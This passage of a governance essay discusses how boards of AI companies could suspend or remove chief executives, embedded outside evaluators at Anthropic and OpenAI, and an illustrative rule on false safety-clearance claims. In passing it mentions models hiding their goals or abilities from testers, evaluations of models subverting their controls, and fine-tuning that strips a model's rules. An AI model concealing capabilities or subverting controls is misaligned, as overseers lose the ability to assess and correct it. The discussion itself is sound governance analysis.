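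Directors should not take a clean access log as proof that nothing has happened, even if the log is complete. Technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further), and Forethought warns that any fine-tuning process could produce a model that ignores its original rules. An executive with one cooperative researcher might therefore never need to use a restricted model. Delaney and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement in February 2026 that it had not achieved the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders. Forethought proposes configuring AI systems to alert independent people when anyone asks for help with a coup, which would add a source of evidence that does not depend on a human witness.

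A capability trigger applies when a company's models become more capable, whether or not anyone is suspected of wrongdoing. Suppose a more capable model raises the harm a leader could do from 90 units to 990, while a mistaken suspension still does 1 unit of damage. The probability of harm needed to justify suspension falls from about 1.1% to 0.1%. That would seem to justify suspending almost any chief executive, but each successor would pose the same danger. Tightening the rules for everyone makes more sense, for example by requiring a second person to approve access that one senior employee could previously use alone.

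It is hard to choose the capability level that should trigger restraints. Kastner's threshold depends partly on whether AI systems can conceal their goals, but a model that can do so may also hide that ability from its testers. Delaney and colleagues suggest a trigger that is easier to observe. A company would issue a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A board could tighten access to the model at the same time. People could still disagree about what "substantially" means, so someone other than the chief executive should decide.

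An independent finding can be the best evidence, but only if the investigator can see the relevant records and the leader cannot control the investigation. Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and they might seem well placed to make such a finding.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess models and how the company trains them (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

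Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun this work. The team has six people, with company equipment, a workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them.

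These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Its readers learn much more about the evidence than readers of WilmerHale's summary of its OpenAI investigation, but they still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

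Evidence of a chief executive's dishonesty might be redacted less than technical evidence, because the date of a safety approval and a false statement about it would rarely help a competitor build a better model. But as long as Anthropic decides what is confidential, an evaluator cannot be sure that it can publish them.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with access that is "not comparable" to an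 employee's. METR will first look for misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses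 only internally.

Anthropic's evaluators might be able to examine some of a chief executive's conduct. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as able to follow decisions about building and deploying models, speak directly to employees, and check that the company is keeping its safety commitments. That description seems to cover a chief executive who skips a promised review. According to the same announcement, there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. An inquiry into candour would probably also need executives' messages and the papers they gave the board, which a risk assessment team doesn't normally use.

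All four assignments at OpenAI concern models, so an evaluator would probably discover executive misconduct only by accident. Apollo, for example, will see records of interventions in training and might notice a change that nobody could explain. But if an engineer told Apollo that the chief executive had ordered staff to ignore a failed review, Apollo could not publish this unless it had independent proof or OpenAI, which the chief executive runs, confirmed it.

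Transluce's agreement has the most useful arrangement for this purpose. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Evidence can then reach people with authority even if the public never sees it. OpenAI could extend the arrangement by letting every evaluator send the committee evidence of executive misconduct, including evidence outside the evaluator's assignment.

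Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. This is a fair objection to comparing the evaluators with bank examiners, who have legal access and whose agencies can suspend a banker. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions.

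A board could partly fix this with a rule requiring it to act on certain findings. The evaluator would then need only enough access to establish a fact and the right to report it to the board. Because the company could still end that access, the rule should also require directors to find out why whenever an evaluator's work stops early. Public funding or legal rights of access would give evaluators more independence. Anthropic aims to have a proposal on how governments could support evaluators by 15 December 2026.

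### A two-stage rule for the safety clearance claim

The following rule is an illustration, and neither company has adopted it. A committee of directors, excluding the chief executive, would administer it.

- **Restriction.** The committee acts if it has reasonable cause to believe that the chief executive gave false information about whether a model had passed a safety review or could skip one. The information must have gone to a director or to someone responsible for getting the model reviewed. The committee must preserve the records and suspend the chief executive's authority over model launches, safety staff and monitoring for up to 21 days. It must provide the allegations in writing within two days.
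- **Removal.** An investigator who reports only to the committee hears the chief executive and the other witnesses. The board may remove the chief executive if there is clear and convincing evidence that the statement was false, and if the chief executive more likely than not knew this or did not care. It must do so if the statement also misled the board or caused the company to skip a review.
- **Expiry.** If the board has not removed the chief executive within 21 days, the suspended powers return automatically. The committee can suspend them again only on new evidence.

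The order comes from banking law, which allows a quick suspension before a full hearing, but the fixed end date is an addition. Removal requires strong proof of the facts because it does more damage than a short restriction. The standard for proving what the leader knew is lower because people rarely leave direct evidence of their knowledge. The board does not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely.

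This rule would cover Murati's claim that Altman told her something false about Kwon's legal advice on skipping a safety review, because she could send the model for review and did. A rule limited to false statements to directors would miss it, since Murati was an executive.

Murati's own account, with any messages that supported it, would give the committee reasonable cause to impose the restriction. The investigator would then need to establish:

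- what Altman told Murati, from his messages if he wrote it down and from both of them if he did not
- what advice Kwon had given, to whom and when, from Kwon and the legal department's files
- whether the rules allowed the model to skip the review, from the safety board's written procedures
- whether the model went through the review, from the safety board's records.

Kwon had advised the company, so lawyer-client confidentiality should not have kept that advice from its directors.

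Meanwhile Altman would remain chief executive and could keep running the business, including the share sale. Someone else would approve launches and oversee the safety staff. That person should not be Murati, because the main witness should not gain power from her own evidence. The directors made her interim chief executive in 2023. Under this rule, the directors could have told employees which statement they were checking and when they would decide. Employees might still have protested, but they would have had a specific question to consider and less reason to fear that the company was about to collapse.

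The formula gives some support for such a limited restriction. Suppose a mistaken restriction does 1 unit of damage and a correct one has an even chance of preventing 90 units of harm. The threshold for imposing it is then 1/46, or about 2.2%. In the earlier illustration, learning that a chief executive had withheld information raised the probability of grave harm from 2% to about 4% at most. An unproved allegation would raise it less, perhaps to 3%. On those figures, the allegation would justify the restriction but fall well short of the 10% threshold for removal, so removal would have to rest on the candour ground.

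The investigation could have ended in several ways. If Kwon had told Altman that a minor update needed no review, and Altman had wrongly treated GPT-4 Turbo as one, the mistake would have justified clearer procedures but not dismissal. If Murati and Altman had remembered a conversation differently and neither had a record, the evidence might not have been clear and convincing, in which case Altman would have regained his powers. If Altman had written that the lawyers had cleared the model, and their files showed that he knew they had refused, the board could have removed him.

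Even then, the rule would not require removal on this claim alone. Murati did not rely on what Altman told her, the model reportedly went through the review, and Altman did not make the statement to the board. His reported assurance to the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one, could be more serious. If the investigator had clear evidence that the assurance was false and found that Altman probably knew it, the rule would require his removal for misleading the board. The rule would not allow removal on that ground if a subordinate had given him the wrong number and he had no reason to doubt it.

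A board that adopted such a rule would also have to protect it. A controlling founder might quickly repeal a bylaw, so the company would do better to put the rule in its charter and require someone other than the founder to consent to changes. It could also commit to the rule in a government contract, since Forethought points out that a leader acting alone cannot remove every contractual safeguard.

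### Leaders who avoid the line, and rivals who push them over it

A careful leader could stop just short of breaking the rule, for example by remarking that the lawyers seemed comfortable with a model and letting a subordinate wrongly conclude that they had cleared it. Certificates that require names and dates make this harder. But a leader can also weaken the review openly, by proposing a faster process with fewer reviewers. Because that may be a reasonable business decision, the board should consult the reviewers privately before agreeing to it.

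A leader may also prepare for a coup without doing anything forbidden. Forethought notes that some misuse of AI looks like lawful activity, such as lobbying, and may become clear only over many sessions. It therefore recommends reviewing patterns of use alongside the user's role and duties. This would help, but reviewers would have to make the kind of judgement that a bright line was supposed to avoid.

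Directors should treat a leader's clean record as only weak evidence that the leader is safe. Suppose that 2% of leaders are dangerous, that 40% of those would break the rule within a year, and that 5% of harmless leaders would break it by mistake. After a year without a violation, the probability that the leader is dangerous falls only from 2% to about 1.3%. Directors also need to keep their power to dismiss a chief executive for reasons the rule does not mention, because otherwise a leader could assume that any act not on the forbidden list is allowed.

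Rivals could also exploit the rule. An executive who wanted the top job could withhold a failed test from the chief executive, wait for a false certificate, and then produce the result. The knowledge requirement should prevent removal in that case, and a record of who received the test result could expose what the executive had done. But the chief executive could still lose control over launches for three weeks, which could be damaging just before a major release, and a rival might want only that delay.

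The committee can reduce this risk by seeking a document or witness independent of the accuser before it acts, if it can do so within a day or two without alerting anyone who might destroy evidence. It should also ban the accuser from taking over the suspended powers and punish knowingly false accusations. Requiring two independent sources in every case would protect leaders better, but it would also protect a leader who made sure only one other person knew about the misconduct.
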